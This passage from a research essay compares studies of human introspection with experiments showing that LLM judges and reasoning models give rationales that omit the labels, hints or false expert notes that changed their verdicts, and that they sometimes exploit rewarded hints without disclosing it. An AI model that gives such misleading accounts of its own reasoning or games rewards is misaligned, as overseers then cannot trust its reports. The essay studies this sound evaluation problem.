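Richard Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested the idea more thoroughly in an experiment that Nisbett and Wilson describe. Women read a long file about an applicant for a crisis counsellor job. The researchers varied five details: whether the file described the applicant as attractive, whether it gave her an excellent academic record, whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk, whether she had been in a serious car accident, and whether the participant expected to meet her. Participants rated how much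 they liked the applicant and how intelligent, sympathetic and flexible she seemed, then reported how each detail had affected each rating.

The researchers measured the real effect of a detail by comparing average ratings with and without it. They also asked observers, who saw no file, questions such as how knowing that someone was attractive would affect their liking for her. They correlated the average answers across the five details.

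| Rating | Participants' reports and observers' predictions | Participants' reports and real effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

Participants were very accurate about intelligence, but so were the observers, whose predictions correlated at 0.98 with the real effects. Most people know that an academic record should affect a judgement of intelligence. Neither group was accurate about the other three ratings.

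An observer control tests whether a self-report is more accurate than an informed outsider's guess. If it isn't, the report provides no evidence of privileged access, or knowledge of one's own decision process that an outsider with the same evidence lacks. Nisbett and Wilson argue that psychologists should require self-reports to pass this test before crediting anyone with awareness of an influence. By this standard, even a correlation of 0.94 is no evidence of self-knowledge.

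Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller replied in 1978 that several of these studies used inappropriate statistical tests. They reanalysed the data from the job-applicant experiment and concluded that participants clearly had some access to their own reasons.

The published correlations are weak evidence for the opposite conclusion. Each covers only five details, so an observed correlation of 0.14 is compatible with a true one anywhere from about −0.85 to 0.91. Averaging also hides what individuals know. If one woman liked the applicant more for spilling coffee and another liked her less, both could report this correctly, but the average would show no effect and no insight. Each participant also read only one version of the file, so to report an effect she had to work out how she would have rated a version she never saw.

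Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, object to the control, arguing that similarity between participants' and observers' answers is a confounded test. A participant may remember what affected her while an observer guesses it, and if both are right, their answers will match. The control is therefore more informative when participants outperform the observers than when the two groups do equally well.

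### Other ways to read the stockings experiment

Adair and Spinner also argue that Nisbett and Wilson's results don't hold up under an analysis of demand characteristics, which are features of an experiment that suggest to participants what the researcher wants. For example, asking people how a paragraph about a messy crib affected them implies that it did. Nisbett and Wilson concede that this could have contributed to the Updike result, and that the shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish.

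They also concede that they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions about what would have an effect were no better than the participants' reports. They concede too that an influence that changes some choices may not be the main reason for any one of them. A shopper who named something other than position could have been right about what mattered most to her.

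Another objection is that Nisbett and Wilson questioned people seconds or minutes after the judgement. By then people had to rely on memory, and being asked for reasons could lead them to fill any gaps with a theory. In 1980, Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon defended a different kind of report, in which people say what they are thinking while they do a task, so they can draw on whatever currently has their attention. Nisbett and Wilson accept that their studies don't show what people could report if they were interrupted in the middle of a judgement or told to pay attention to their thinking. But thinking aloud would help only with influences that people notice, and the shoppers gave no sign of having noticed the effect of position.

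*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical rereading of the stockings experiment, argues that sceptics have confused a decision process with its causes. On this view, a shopper might know that she compared the pairs and chose the last because it seemed best, without knowing what made it seem best. This is a reasonable defence of introspection, but it doesn't make the shoppers' stated reasons a good guide to what caused their choices, which is what someone needs to know to identify the criteria a judge actually uses.

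The word "why" is also ambiguous. Bortolotti (2017), in *Stranger than Fiction*, imagines three shoppers who all say that they chose the brightest pair:

- Sylvia really did choose it because it looked brightest to her. She is wrong about the stockings but right about her reason.
- Roberto chose it because of its position. He is confabulating, which means sincerely giving an explanation that isn't based on the relevant evidence. His explanation is false, but a confabulated one can be true by accident.
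- Swati also chose it because of its position, but she thinks that the interviewer wants a justification, so she names a good reason for choosing stockings.

Bortolotti thinks that most of the shoppers were probably like Roberto, but the experiment can't distinguish the three cases. Sylvia's case is a problem for anyone who relies on explanations, because the pair's position may have made it look brighter. Her explanation would then be true but leave out the influence that a tester most needs to know about. Swati's misunderstanding is easier to prevent, because "What affected your choice?" is less likely than "Why did you choose this?" to produce a justification.

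### Explaining a choice they never made

The stockings experiment shows that position affected the group, but not which shoppers it affected. Choice blindness experiments avoid this problem by asking each person to explain a choice that the researchers know that person didn't make. In *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) proposed the method as a way to continue Nisbett and Wilson's work, and said that no research programme had done so.

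In the original version of the experiment, people looked at two photographs of faces and chose the one they found more attractive. The experimenter sometimes used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph and asked why they had chosen it. People objected in only 13% of these trials. In most of the others, they gave reasons for preferring the face they had rejected.

Wu tested whether people and model judges would defend a choice they hadn't made. The 50 people did the kind of annotation that AI developers use as training data, reading pairs of AI responses and picking the better one. On four of each person's comparisons, the next page showed the rejected response under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a justification. The annotators failed to report 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 reported none.

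When asked to choose between answers to why people call Lucifer the morning star, one annotator picked the answer that discussed the planet Venus. The annotator then saw the rejected answer in its place and praised its "specific and accurate information", although it wrongly said that Lucifer was a planet. Across the experiment, justifications for unnoticed swaps were about as long as genuine ones and took about as long to write, so neither length nor writing time would have helped a reader pick out the false ones.

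But annotators who didn't report a swap may still have noticed it. In Wu's experiment, 40% of annotators showed some awareness of the swaps, and nine who hadn't reported any described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards. Some justifications fitted the response the annotator had originally chosen rather than the one on the screen. The page showed only one response and no label, so an annotator who suspected a swap had no easy way to check.

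*Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) tested directly whether people notice swaps without reporting them. In the first experiment, 41 people chose between colour photographs on a computer, which eight times showed them the wrong photograph as their choice. They reported 56% of the swaps. Afterwards, the researchers explained the trick and asked participants to pick out the swapped pairs from a sheet showing every pair. Participants identified 115 of the 138 swaps they hadn't reported (83%), while wrongly picking only about 3% of the unswapped pairs.

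People's pupils, which widen with surprise, also widened more after a swap than after a normal trial, even when the person said nothing. Ten participants never objected. Nine of them said they had thought the swaps were part of the experiment, and eight of the ten admitted giving reasons for the photograph they hadn't chosen. These people knew the choice wasn't theirs, so they were going along with the experimenter rather than confabulating, much as a model judge may defer to a user who misstates its verdict.

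The results were weaker in a second experiment, where 23 people chose between black-and-white photographs of faces. Participants later identified only 20 of the 68 unreported swaps (29%), against a false alarm rate of about 9%. Their pupils still widened after swaps they never identified, which could mean they had noticed and forgotten, or that the pupil responds to a mismatch without awareness. People clearly often notice a swap without reporting it, but Grassi and colleagues used eight swaps among 30 choices and no sleight of hand, so their results can't show how many people noticed in the original experiment.

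Choice blindness is therefore poor evidence that people don't know what they chose. But people could give a convincing reason for a choice they hadn't made, whether or not they noticed the swap.

### People who knew their own weights

People do much better when they report how heavily they weighed each feature on a list. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had people make 100 choices between pairs of rental homes. A table listed nine attributes of each home, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. Afterwards, participants rated how much each attribute had mattered to their choices. The researchers fitted weights to each person's choices and compared them with the weights the person reported.

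The average correlation was 0.80. It was 0.86 in a second study that gave each person a different set of homes, and 0.57 in a third where people chose between real films and then had to watch the trailer for one of their choices. The researchers described the studies of homes to 147 decision scientists, who predicted a correlation of 0.44 on average. Only three of them predicted one as high as 0.80.

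About half of the participants in the studies of homes relied on a single attribute, so they could get a near-perfect correlation just by naming it. Excluding these participants, the average correlations were still 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. Morris and colleagues also note that earlier researchers assumed everyone adds up all the attributes with graded weights, but only 40% of their own participants did. The rest used shortcuts, such as giving equal weight to every attribute they cared about. Fitting the wrong kind of rule can make an accurate report look inaccurate, which is also a risk with model graders.

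The researchers then showed new participants all the choices that one of the original participants had made, and paid them a bonus for correctly estimating that person's weights. These observers' average correlation was lower than that of the original participants' own reports by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films, which puts it at about 0.63 and 0.32. This was a much harder test of the original participants' reports than the one in the job-applicant experiment, because the observers had the full record of choices and, unlike the original participants, were paid for accuracy.

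The participants may have done better than outsiders because they already knew their own preferences, rather than through introspection. Someone who knew that she hated small homes could have reported this without remembering any of her 100 choices. Morris and colleagues think this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, but they can't rule it out. The distinction matters less in practice, because either way the reports contained information that an informed outsider couldn't get from the choices.

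These results are also compatible with the stockings experiment. All nine attributes were sensible reasons for choosing a home, and participants saw all nine in a table every time they chose. The researchers didn't test whether participants knew if they favoured the home on the left or the right. A participant with a strong position bias could have reported all nine weights perfectly while being unaware of that bias.

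### Parents choosing schools

*Parental rights or parental wrongs* (Cash and Oppenheimer, 2024) used a similar method and got weaker results. People made 14 choices, each between three imaginary high schools described by seven attributes, such as graduation rate and average test score. They then said what percentage of their decisions had depended on each attribute. The average correlation between these stated weights and the weights fitted to their choices was 0.52 for a general sample of 191 people and 0.54 for 202 parents whose oldest child was of high-school age, so the parents evidently didn't have much more insight.

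To find out how high the correlation could have been, the researchers simulated people who followed their stated weights exactly. The simulated correlations were 0.79 and 0.77, so measurement error seems to account for only part of the parents' inaccuracy. The simulation may understate the effect of measurement error, because the simulated people always chose the school with the highest score and real people are less consistent.

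The two studies also calculated their correlations differently. Morris and colleagues correlated the nine weights within each person, which shows whether people know which attributes matter most to them. Cash and Oppenheimer correlated the weights for each attribute across people, which shows whether those who say they care more than others about graduation rates really do. If every parent gave graduation rates about 30% of the weight and said so, the first method would show excellent self-knowledge, while the second could show none because parents would barely differ. The gap between 0.54 and 0.86 therefore doesn't show that people understand their choice of home better than their choice of school.

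Cash and Oppenheimer also measured how often the predicted choice of school would change if the stated weights replaced the fitted ones. Across their studies, it would have changed in 16% to 21% of cases. The stated weights were often wrong in detail, but they predicted the same school as the fitted weights about four times out of five.

People also seemed to understate how much they relied on someone else's verdict. In one study, some participants saw an overall grade for each school from an invented ratings website. The grade's average fitted weight was 12% to 17%, depending on the condition, while participants estimated it at 6% to 12%. Noise in the fitted weights may explain part of this gap, since it tends to push low weights up.

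### What separates accurate reports from inaccurate ones

People were most accurate about features they had deliberately compared and that anyone would accept as reasons. They were least accurate about what Nisbett and Wilson call the mechanics of judgment, such as the order of the options, their position, and the contrast with what came just before. A teacher who marks an average essay harshly after reading a brilliant one will probably look for the reason in the average essay itself. Nisbett and Wilson also expect people to overlook absences. For example, if a colleague never says anything friendly, someone may sense dislike but attribute that impression to a remark the colleague did make.

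Asking people directly about such an influence doesn't solve the problem, because they may then report it too readily. In one of Nisbett and Wilson's experiments, 81 students memorised word pairs such as "ocean" and "moon", which made them more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. The pairs doubled the frequency of such answers from 10% to 20%. Almost no one mentioned the pairs unprompted, and students gave reasons like "My mother uses Tide". When asked directly, about a third said that the pairs had probably affected them. But for some answers nobody reported an influence, and for one, 2.4 times as many students reported an influence as had probably been influenced. In another experiment, the noise of a power saw had no detectable effect on ratings of a film, but 55% of the people who heard it said that it had lowered at least one of their ratings.

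People may also report causes accurately when they process information attentively, as MacCoun (1983) proposed in *In Search of Introspection*. Morris and colleagues told participants at the start to notice how they were choosing, though not that they would have to report it. The results for homes and films fit MacCoun's proposal but don't test it, because every participant got the same instruction. Nisbett and Wilson also expect reports to become more stereotyped with time, as people forget the details and rely more on their theories.

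In the study by Morris and colleagues, the accuracy of people's reports ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, even under the same conditions. Reasoning ability, attention and how insightful people believed themselves to be did not reliably predict who would be accurate, so an evaluator can't identify trustworthy reports by asking people how well they know themselves.

Training in a set of rules can also make reports accurate without any self-knowledge. Nisbett and Wilson discuss older studies in which clinical psychologists and stockbrokers reported how they weighted test scores or financial indicators. Their reports at least partly matched the weights fitted to their actual judgements, but they had learned explicit rules for such judgements and could have recited them without judging any cases. Nisbett and Wilson therefore recommend asking for the weights before the person judges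 anything, or asking what weights a typical colleague would use. Only the extra accuracy of the person's later report on their own judgements can count as evidence of self-knowledge. A model grader can likewise repeat the rubric in its prompt, so a tester should ask it for its weights before it grades any answers, and give another model the same rubric and question.

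## When judges' rationales omit what moved the verdict

No shopper in the stockings experiment mentioned position when explaining a choice. Marioriyad and colleagues ran a similar test on model judges. They attached irrelevant labels to two answers, swapped the labels, and checked whether the judge changed its choice and whether it mentioned the labels in its written reason. Several kinds of label often changed the choice, but most judges almost never mentioned them.

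### Six judges and six kinds of label

The researchers took 100 pairs of answers from ELI5, a collection of simple explanations from Reddit, and 100 pairs of texts from LitBench, a creative-writing benchmark. After each pair they added a sentence about each text, such as "Response 1 was written recently (in 2025)" and a similar sentence dating the other to 1950. Other labels described the author as a human, an expert, a language model or an unknown source, or gave the author's education, age, gender or ethnicity. Each judge saw every pair with both arrangements of the labels, and gave its choice and a brief reason.

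The paper defines the verdict shift rate as the share of pairs in which the judge's choice flips, but its tables report how much more often the judge picks the first response when that response carries one label than when it carries the other. Flips in opposite directions cancel out in this figure. If 40 of 100 pairs flip toward the newer date and 8 flip toward the older one, 48% of pairs flip but the net shift is 32 points. The true share of flips is therefore at least as large as the published figure.

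In the table below, the first number in each cell is the net shift, in percentage points, toward the text with the newer date or the educated author. The second is the share of rationales that mention the label.

| Judge | Dates, creative writing | Education, factual answers | Education, creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 / 0% | 14 / 2.5% | 8 / 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 / 1% | 14 / 3.5% | 19 / 3% |
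| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 / 0% | 32 / 3% | 65 / 1.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 / 0% | 36 / 58% | 35 / 6.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 29 / 5% | 51 / 76% | 74 / 13% |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 / 0% | 36 / 7% | 46 / 5.5% |

Claude 3 Haiku is the most extreme case. Swapping the dates changed its choice in at least 71 of the 100 creative-writing pairs, but none of its 200 rationales mentioned a date.

Qwen3-235B mentioned dates much more often on factual answers, in 57% of its rationales, but its choices still shifted by 32 points. Gemma 3 27B mentioned them in 46% and shifted by 37 points. Mentioning the label evidently didn't stop either judge from relying on it, though someone reading the rationales would at least have learned that dates might matter. GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B shifted by 30 and 37 points on the same answers without mentioning dates.

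The two more open judges, Gemma and Qwen, rarely or never mentioned dates when judging creative writing. Gemma's mentions fell from 46% to zero and Qwen's from 57% to 5%, while their net shifts barely changed. They may have left dates out because an old date is a plausible objection to a scientific explanation but not to a story. This would fit Nisbett and Wilson's theory that people report the influences that sound plausible.

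Marioriyad and colleagues also conclude that creative writing makes the biases stronger. Their figures support this less clearly. Qwen's preference for educated authors rose from 51 points on factual answers to 74 on creative writing, but dates swayed five of the six judges less on creative writing.

The labels for age and source had smaller effects. All six judges favoured texts by supposedly older authors, by 7 to 31 points, and none mentioned age in a rationale about creative writing. GPT-4o preferred a "human" label to a "language model" label by 6 points on factual answers and 16 on creative writing. No judge mentioned the source in more than 2% of its rationales. With only 100 pairs per test, a net shift of a few points could be chance.

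Gender and ethnicity labels produced no consistent preference, with net shifts between −6 and 8 points. This rules out a large average bias, but individual verdicts could still have flipped in opposite directions and cancelled out. Qwen still mentioned ethnicity in 46% of its rationales for factual answers, with a net shift of −3, and Gemma mentioned it in 25%, with a net shift of zero. Whether a rationale mentions a label is therefore weak evidence of whether the label affected the verdict.

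An earlier workshop paper by three of the same researchers, *The Silent Judge*, found the same preferences for recent dates and expert authors in GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. All of these judges are now old models.

### Newer judges with access to the evidence

Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, tested more recent judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7. The judges assessed whether an AI agent had completed a task, and they could run code, query databases and inspect files. The researchers added a false note saying that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite of the judge's original verdict. They ran each case three times with the note and three times without it, and compared the majority verdicts. The note overturned up to 40% of the verdicts that had been correct, depending on the judge and the kind of task.

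Some of the rationales openly stated the cause of the wrong verdict. In one case, an agent had copied 200 customer records into a database, but the judge also saw a false report that the migration had failed. The judge checked the records and wrote that the evidence "strongly indicates the migration was completed successfully". It then wrongly failed the agent, explaining, "I defer to the expert's judgment with moderate confidence".

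Other rationales gave a different reason. One agent had sorted files into new folders, and without the note the judge passed it. With the note, the judge again confirmed that all 21 files had moved but failed the agent on the grounds that some placements were "debatable". An author who read this would rearrange the files, although the same arrangement had passed without the note.

In a third case, the task required three distinct macros (short recorded commands) for a text editor. The judge confirmed that the work met every stated requirement. In its working notes, it then guessed what the "pre-screener likely flagged" and decided that two of the macros were trivial. In the final reason that Brown and colleagues quote, the judge said only that the work missed the "spirit" of the requirement. The notes showed the expert's influence, but the judge's explanation of its score presented that influence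 as an objection to the macros.

Brown and colleagues had three language models classify the verdicts that the note had spoiled. In 67% of these cases for Sonnet 4.6 and 75% for Opus 4.7, the judge had investigated much as before, reached the correct conclusion, and then overridden it. This category includes both the judge that openly deferred and the one that called the placements debatable, so the percentages don't measure how often judges acknowledged the note. The examples show that newer judges can name such a cue or give another reason in its place, but not how often they do each.

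### Hints missing from models' reasoning

Researchers had already found omissions of this kind in models answering questions rather than grading. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues planted biases in reasoning problems, such as a remark in which the user suggested an answer. The suggestions swayed the models' answers, but the step-by-step reasoning didn't mention them.

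In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues repeated the test on models trained to reason at length. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that disclosed it, so length does not indicate completeness. In another experiment, training rewarded models for answers they could get by exploiting hints. The models learned to exploit the hints but disclosed doing so less than 2% of the time.

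In a follow-up, *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave the same six kinds of hint to twelve open reasoning models. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's training method and family predicted its rate better than its size did. The low figures for Claude and DeepSeek-R1 therefore don't apply to reasoning models in general.

Young's keyword search found acknowledgements of the influence in about 87.5% of the models' private reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. Young suggests that models recognise the influence and then suppress it. Final answers are also much shorter, so some of the gap may come from ordinary summarising. The short reason that a grader returns with its score is more like the final answer than the private reasoning. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate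 Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* that each step from raw reasoning to a summary to a published explanation can lose or distort information.

Whether a model acknowledges a hint also depends on the kind of hint. Young describes a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles. It acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2%. A grader might similarly mention a label that it treats as misleading but omit one that it treats as useful.

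### Editing the explanation to see whether the score follows

The label experiments change a possible cause of the verdict and check whether the explanation mentions it. *How (Un)faithful are Explainable LLM-based NLG Metrics?* (Terentowicz, Lango and Dušek, 2025) instead tests natural language generation (NLG) metrics by changing the explanation and checking whether the score changes. Three open models graded summaries and stories. Each model listed the errors it found, explained each one and rated its severity from 1 to 5, then gave an overall score from 1 to 5. The researchers edited this list and had the model produce the score again, with the edited list in place of the original.

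If the score depended on the listed errors, making all of them more serious should usually lower it. Raising every severity rating by two points changed only 21% to 68% of scores, depending on the model and dataset. When the researchers also rewrote the explanations to sound more serious, 26% to 79% changed. They then added a critical error of maximum severity, covering the whole text, with an explanation saying that it "completely compromises the quality of this text". This changed 19% to 71% of scores, and fewer than half for each of the three models on stories.

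Some scores moved in the wrong direction. In one set of results on the factual accuracy of summaries, lowering every severity rating by one point reduced the scores of about 10% of the summaries that had received top marks. The models generally responded more to the wording of an explanation than to its severity number. An author who reads "severity 4" therefore can't assume that making the error less serious will raise the score.

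This is good evidence that the score doesn't follow from the written list alone, but weaker evidence that the original list was wrong. The models could still see the text they were grading, and the critical error was invented, so a careful grader would have been right to discount it. A text that already has the lowest score also can't be marked down. And the original list might have named the qualities that led to the score, even if the model took them from the text and not from the list.

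Terentowicz and colleagues mention an exception, TIGERScore, a grader that computes its score by adding up the penalties it lists. Its explanation therefore determines its score, but its scores match people's less closely.

*Cherry-pick Override* (2026) documents a similar gap without any editing. Judges assessed claims against evidence and could return a verdict other than "supported" or "refuted" when the evidence was mixed. In one condition, they listed the evidence on each side before giving a verdict. When a judge gave a one-sided verdict on mixed evidence, it had usually listed items on both sides, so a rationale can contain everything relevant to a verdict without determining it.

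### Explanations that did reflect the text

Graders' explanations reflect a feature better when it is part of the text and belongs in the rubric. In *Beyond Agreement*, Wang, Hu and Zhao (2024) edited 200 essays by school pupils learning English, applying each of eight kinds of edit to 25 essays. GPT-4 Turbo scored the original and edited versions and wrote feedback on both. Three linguistics students then compared the two pieces of feedback, without seeing the essays, and tried to tell which reflected the edit.

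| Edit | Pairs in which the feedback reflected it |
|---|---|
| More complex vocabulary and sentences | 100% |
| Words in the wrong order | 80% |
| Errors corrected | 72% |
| Spelling errors added | 68% |
| Subject–verb agreement errors added | 48% |
| Sentences shuffled within paragraphs | 40% |
| Simpler vocabulary and sentences | 32% |
| Sentences shuffled across the whole essay | 20% |

Edits that changed the score more tended to show up more clearly in the feedback. Adding spelling errors lowered GPT-4 Turbo's scores by about 0.7 points on a five-point scale, while simplifying the language lowered them by less than 0.1. The researchers suggest shuffling was hard to detect because the feedback criticised the organisation of most essays anyway.

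The conditions were favourable, however, because the prompt asked separately about organisation, language use and conventions such as spelling, and the students knew which kind of change to look for. GPT-4 Turbo also wrote the feedback after the score, so it could have found the spelling errors by rereading the essay rather than reporting what led to the score of 3. The result supports using feedback to learn about the essay, but the study didn't test whether the feedback would mention an influence from outside the rubric.

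*Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (2024) tested whether judges' explanations mention errors that their scores don't reflect. The researchers planted errors in answers and collected the cases in which a judge scored the damaged answer as highly as the original. They then had GPT-3.5 Turbo search the judge's explanations for any report of a mistake. The explanations sometimes identified the error without penalising it, but they were only marginally more useful than the scores for detecting errors.

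The more recent *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (Han, Shin and colleagues, 2026) found explanations that helped people diagnose a judge. The researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet grade one-sentence interpretations of remarks from interviews with mathematics teachers. People rated 60 of the interpretations for comparison, and the researchers examined the cases with the largest disagreements.

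In one case, an interviewer said "Right, right, oh my god, that's a lot", and a model interpreted this as astonishment. People rated the interpretation 4.89 out of 5. The judge gave it the equivalent of a 2 for faithfulness to the source because it "introduces information not explicitly stated". The judge gave a similar reason for marking down an interpretation that inferred a teacher's frustration. These explanations suggested that the judge was too literal in reading the rubric, which rewarded staying close to the source. The scores alone would have shown only that the judge disagreed with people.

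But the judge didn't apply this standard consistently. In one example, which Han and colleagues print in shortened form, a speaker said "Mmm, for math teacher. Yeah, okay", and a model wrote that the speaker was describing extensive experience as an educator. The printed remark doesn't mention extensive experience. People rated the model's description 2.22, but the judge gave it full marks and called it faithful to the speaker's statement. Han and colleagues suggest that the judge rewarded a match in topic. If so, the criterion it used was closer to surface similarity than to the rule it cited when marking others down.

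Han and colleagues didn't edit any interpretations to test the judge's reasons. A tester could rewrite "The interviewer is astonished" as "The interviewer says that it is a lot" and check whether the score rises. Until someone runs that test, the literal reading is a well-supported hypothesis about the judge rather than a measured criterion.

### Does leaving out a cue make a reason unfaithful?

Marioriyad and colleagues count a judge as unfaithful when a label shifts its verdict and its rationale doesn't mention the label. But their prompt asked for "a brief explanation of why this response is better", and a date isn't what makes one story better than another. A judge could therefore answer truthfully and leave the date out, like Swati, the shopper who thinks the interviewer wants a justification. A sentence or two must also leave out most of what affected the choice. Still, the prompt can't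 fully explain the omissions, because Qwen and Gemma mentioned dates in about half of their rationales for factual answers under the same instructions.

If an explanation is merely incomplete, the missing cue should appear when the model is asked often enough. One model tested by Zaman and Srivastava nearly always mentioned a professor's opinion eventually, but their other models did so less than half the time, even with 16 attempts. Claude 3 Haiku's failure to mention dates is even harder to explain as incompleteness. If it had a 2% chance of mentioning the date in each rationale, the chance of no mention in 200 rationales would be about 2%. Collecting more rationales with the same prompt would therefore be a poor way to discover this bias.

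A rationale can also omit an influence without denying it. For example, one that praises a story's imagery leaves open whether the date mattered. Testing whether a judge would deny the influence requires a follow-up question, and Marioriyad and colleagues made only a single request for each verdict. Mehta's experiment included follow-up questions, and models denied the influence in most of the cases where they had followed a hint without mentioning it. Such denials are stronger evidence of a false self-report than omissions are.

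One objection is that a cue may change how the judge perceives the text. Suppose the 1950 label makes a story seem old-fashioned, and the judge rejects it for old-fashioned prose. The judge's reason would then be true but incomplete. The same was true of the reason given by Sylvia, the shopper, because the last pair of stockings really did look brightest to her.

*The human-authorship halo* (2025) provides evidence that authorship labels change how judges describe a text as well as which text they choose. AI evaluators compared pairs of texts, with one labelled as written by a human and the other as written by AI. When the labels were swapped, the evaluators reversed their choice in 1,899 of 5,846 pairs (32.5%). The study also tracked six criteria that the evaluators cited in their rationales. When a criterion switched from favouring one text to the other, it moved toward the text with the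 human label in 85% to 97% of cases, depending on the criterion. Judgements of clarity and novelty switched much less often than the others.

These results fit the perception account, but they fit another equally well, in which the label may have determined the choice and the judge then looked for merits in the text it had chosen. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) calls this rationalization bias, tests for it with similar label swaps, and presents a remedy. To separate the two accounts, a tester could have the judge rate one labelled text at a time on style alone, so that it has no choice to defend. If the label still changed the rating, it would be affecting more than how the judge justifies a choice.

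The two accounts have the same practical result for an author. If the judge criticises the style of a text labelled as AI-written, rewriting the style may not help, but removing the label could reverse the verdict. The rationale is a poor guide to what would change the verdict, even if it accurately describes how the judge assessed the text.

An unmentioned cue might also affect the verdict without producing any judgement that the model could put into words. Xu and colleagues reproduced the effects of cues by changing judges' internal activations, and they describe bias as an internal mapping from surface cues to scores. They also used those activation patterns to predict where judges would become less reliable on three held-out benchmarks. People with access to a model's internals may therefore be able to detect a cue's influence even when the rationale doesn't mention it.

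Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that removing parts of the input is an unreliable test of a language model's explanation, because the model may ignore the input and rely on what it already knows. For instance, a model may still predict the sentiment of a review after every emotional word has been removed. This is a good reason for caution when a verdict stays the same, but it doesn't undermine the label experiments, where changing only the labels reversed the verdict.

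A reader's success in spotting an influence also doesn't prove that the explanation helped. Li, Ma and colleagues gave reasoning models questions with hints attributed to an authority, then had another model identify which answers the hints had changed. It was correct on a small set of cases, but so was a simple rule that looked only at the final answers. Seven analyses of the models' internals found no compact mechanism behind the effect, so the researchers left open whether the reasoning was faithful. Similarly, a tester can detect a grader's bias by swapping the labels and comparing the verdicts, without reading the rationales.

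## Whether a model can report the weights behind its decisions

When a grader's reported weights don't match the weights fitted to its verdicts, either set could be wrong. Researchers can remove most of this doubt by choosing the weights themselves. They train a model on thousands of decisions that follow those weights, without mentioning them, and then ask the model what the weights are.

### Planting random weights

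Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, did this with GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini, both now old models. They invented 100 agents, each with one kind of decision to make. Macbeth chose between condos, for example, and Thor between refrigerators. Every option had five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. The researchers drew five random weights between −100 and 100 for each agent, who always chose the option with the higher score:

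score = ω₁o₁ + ω₂o₂ + … + ω₅o₅

Each ω is the weight on an attribute, and each o is the option's value on that attribute, rescaled so that square feet and decibels are comparable. Macbeth was as likely to want a small condo with low ceilings as a large one with high ceilings, so common sense was no help in guessing his weights.

Each model trained on 50 choices per agent, or 5,000 in all, and then made 50 new choices for each agent. The weights fitted to these new choices correlated with the planted ones at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, so both models had learned the preferences well. In separate conversations, the researchers showed the models more pairs and asked how heavily they had weighted each attribute. They told the models not to reveal their choices, so the conversations contained no choices from which the models could work out their weights.

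Across all agents and attributes, the reported weights correlated with the fitted ones at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. When the models reported weights for the same agents without this training, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01. The trained models' reports must therefore have contained information from the training choices, not just general beliefs about condos.

Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models to report accurately by showing each one the correct weights for half of the agents. They tested it on the other half, for which it had still seen only choices. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. These are close to the 0.80 found for people choosing homes, although that figure averages correlations within each person, while the models' correlations pool all 500 weights.

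A model can score well on a correlation of this kind by knowing only the direction of each preference. If weights are spread evenly between −100 and 100, a report that gets every direction right but treats all the sizes as equal will correlate with them at 0.87. A model that got 81% of the directions right and knew nothing about sizes would score 0.54. Someone questioning a grader usually knows most of the directions already, since almost any grader will favour accuracy and clarity. They need to find out how much each criterion counts, and these correlations don't show how well the models knew that.

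### Preferences that nobody planted

Few of a grader's preferences come from an experiment like this, so it matters whether training in accurate reporting also improves reports about preferences a model already had. In their third experiment, Plunkett and colleagues introduced 100 new agents, each with a new kind of decision, such as which cereal Jean Valjean would prefer. The models had not been trained on these agents, so they had to rely on their own ideas of what each would like. The correlation between the models' reported weights and the fitted ones rose after this training, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini.

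The improvement is large, but these weights weren't random, so the models could now use common sense to guess them. A model that picks the cheaper, more filling cereal for a poor man can also guess that price and portion size mattered. The training may have taught the models to express such guesses better on a scale from −100 to 100. The researchers could have tested this by asking GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to estimate each other's weights, but they report no such comparison.

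Other studies of unplanted preferences have found that models' reports are partly right. In Freedman and Toni's study, the attribute a model named as most important often differed from the one that mattered most according to the fitted weights. In three settings, the researchers examined these disagreements by removing the information about each attribute. Removing the fitted attribute changed the choice in 59% of 314 cases, and removing the named attribute changed it in 36%, so the fitted weights were usually the better guide. However, many of the disagreements occurred when the top two attributes contributed almost equally to the choice. The mismatch rate was 42% in the quarter of cases where their contributions were closest, and 11% in the quarter where they were furthest apart.

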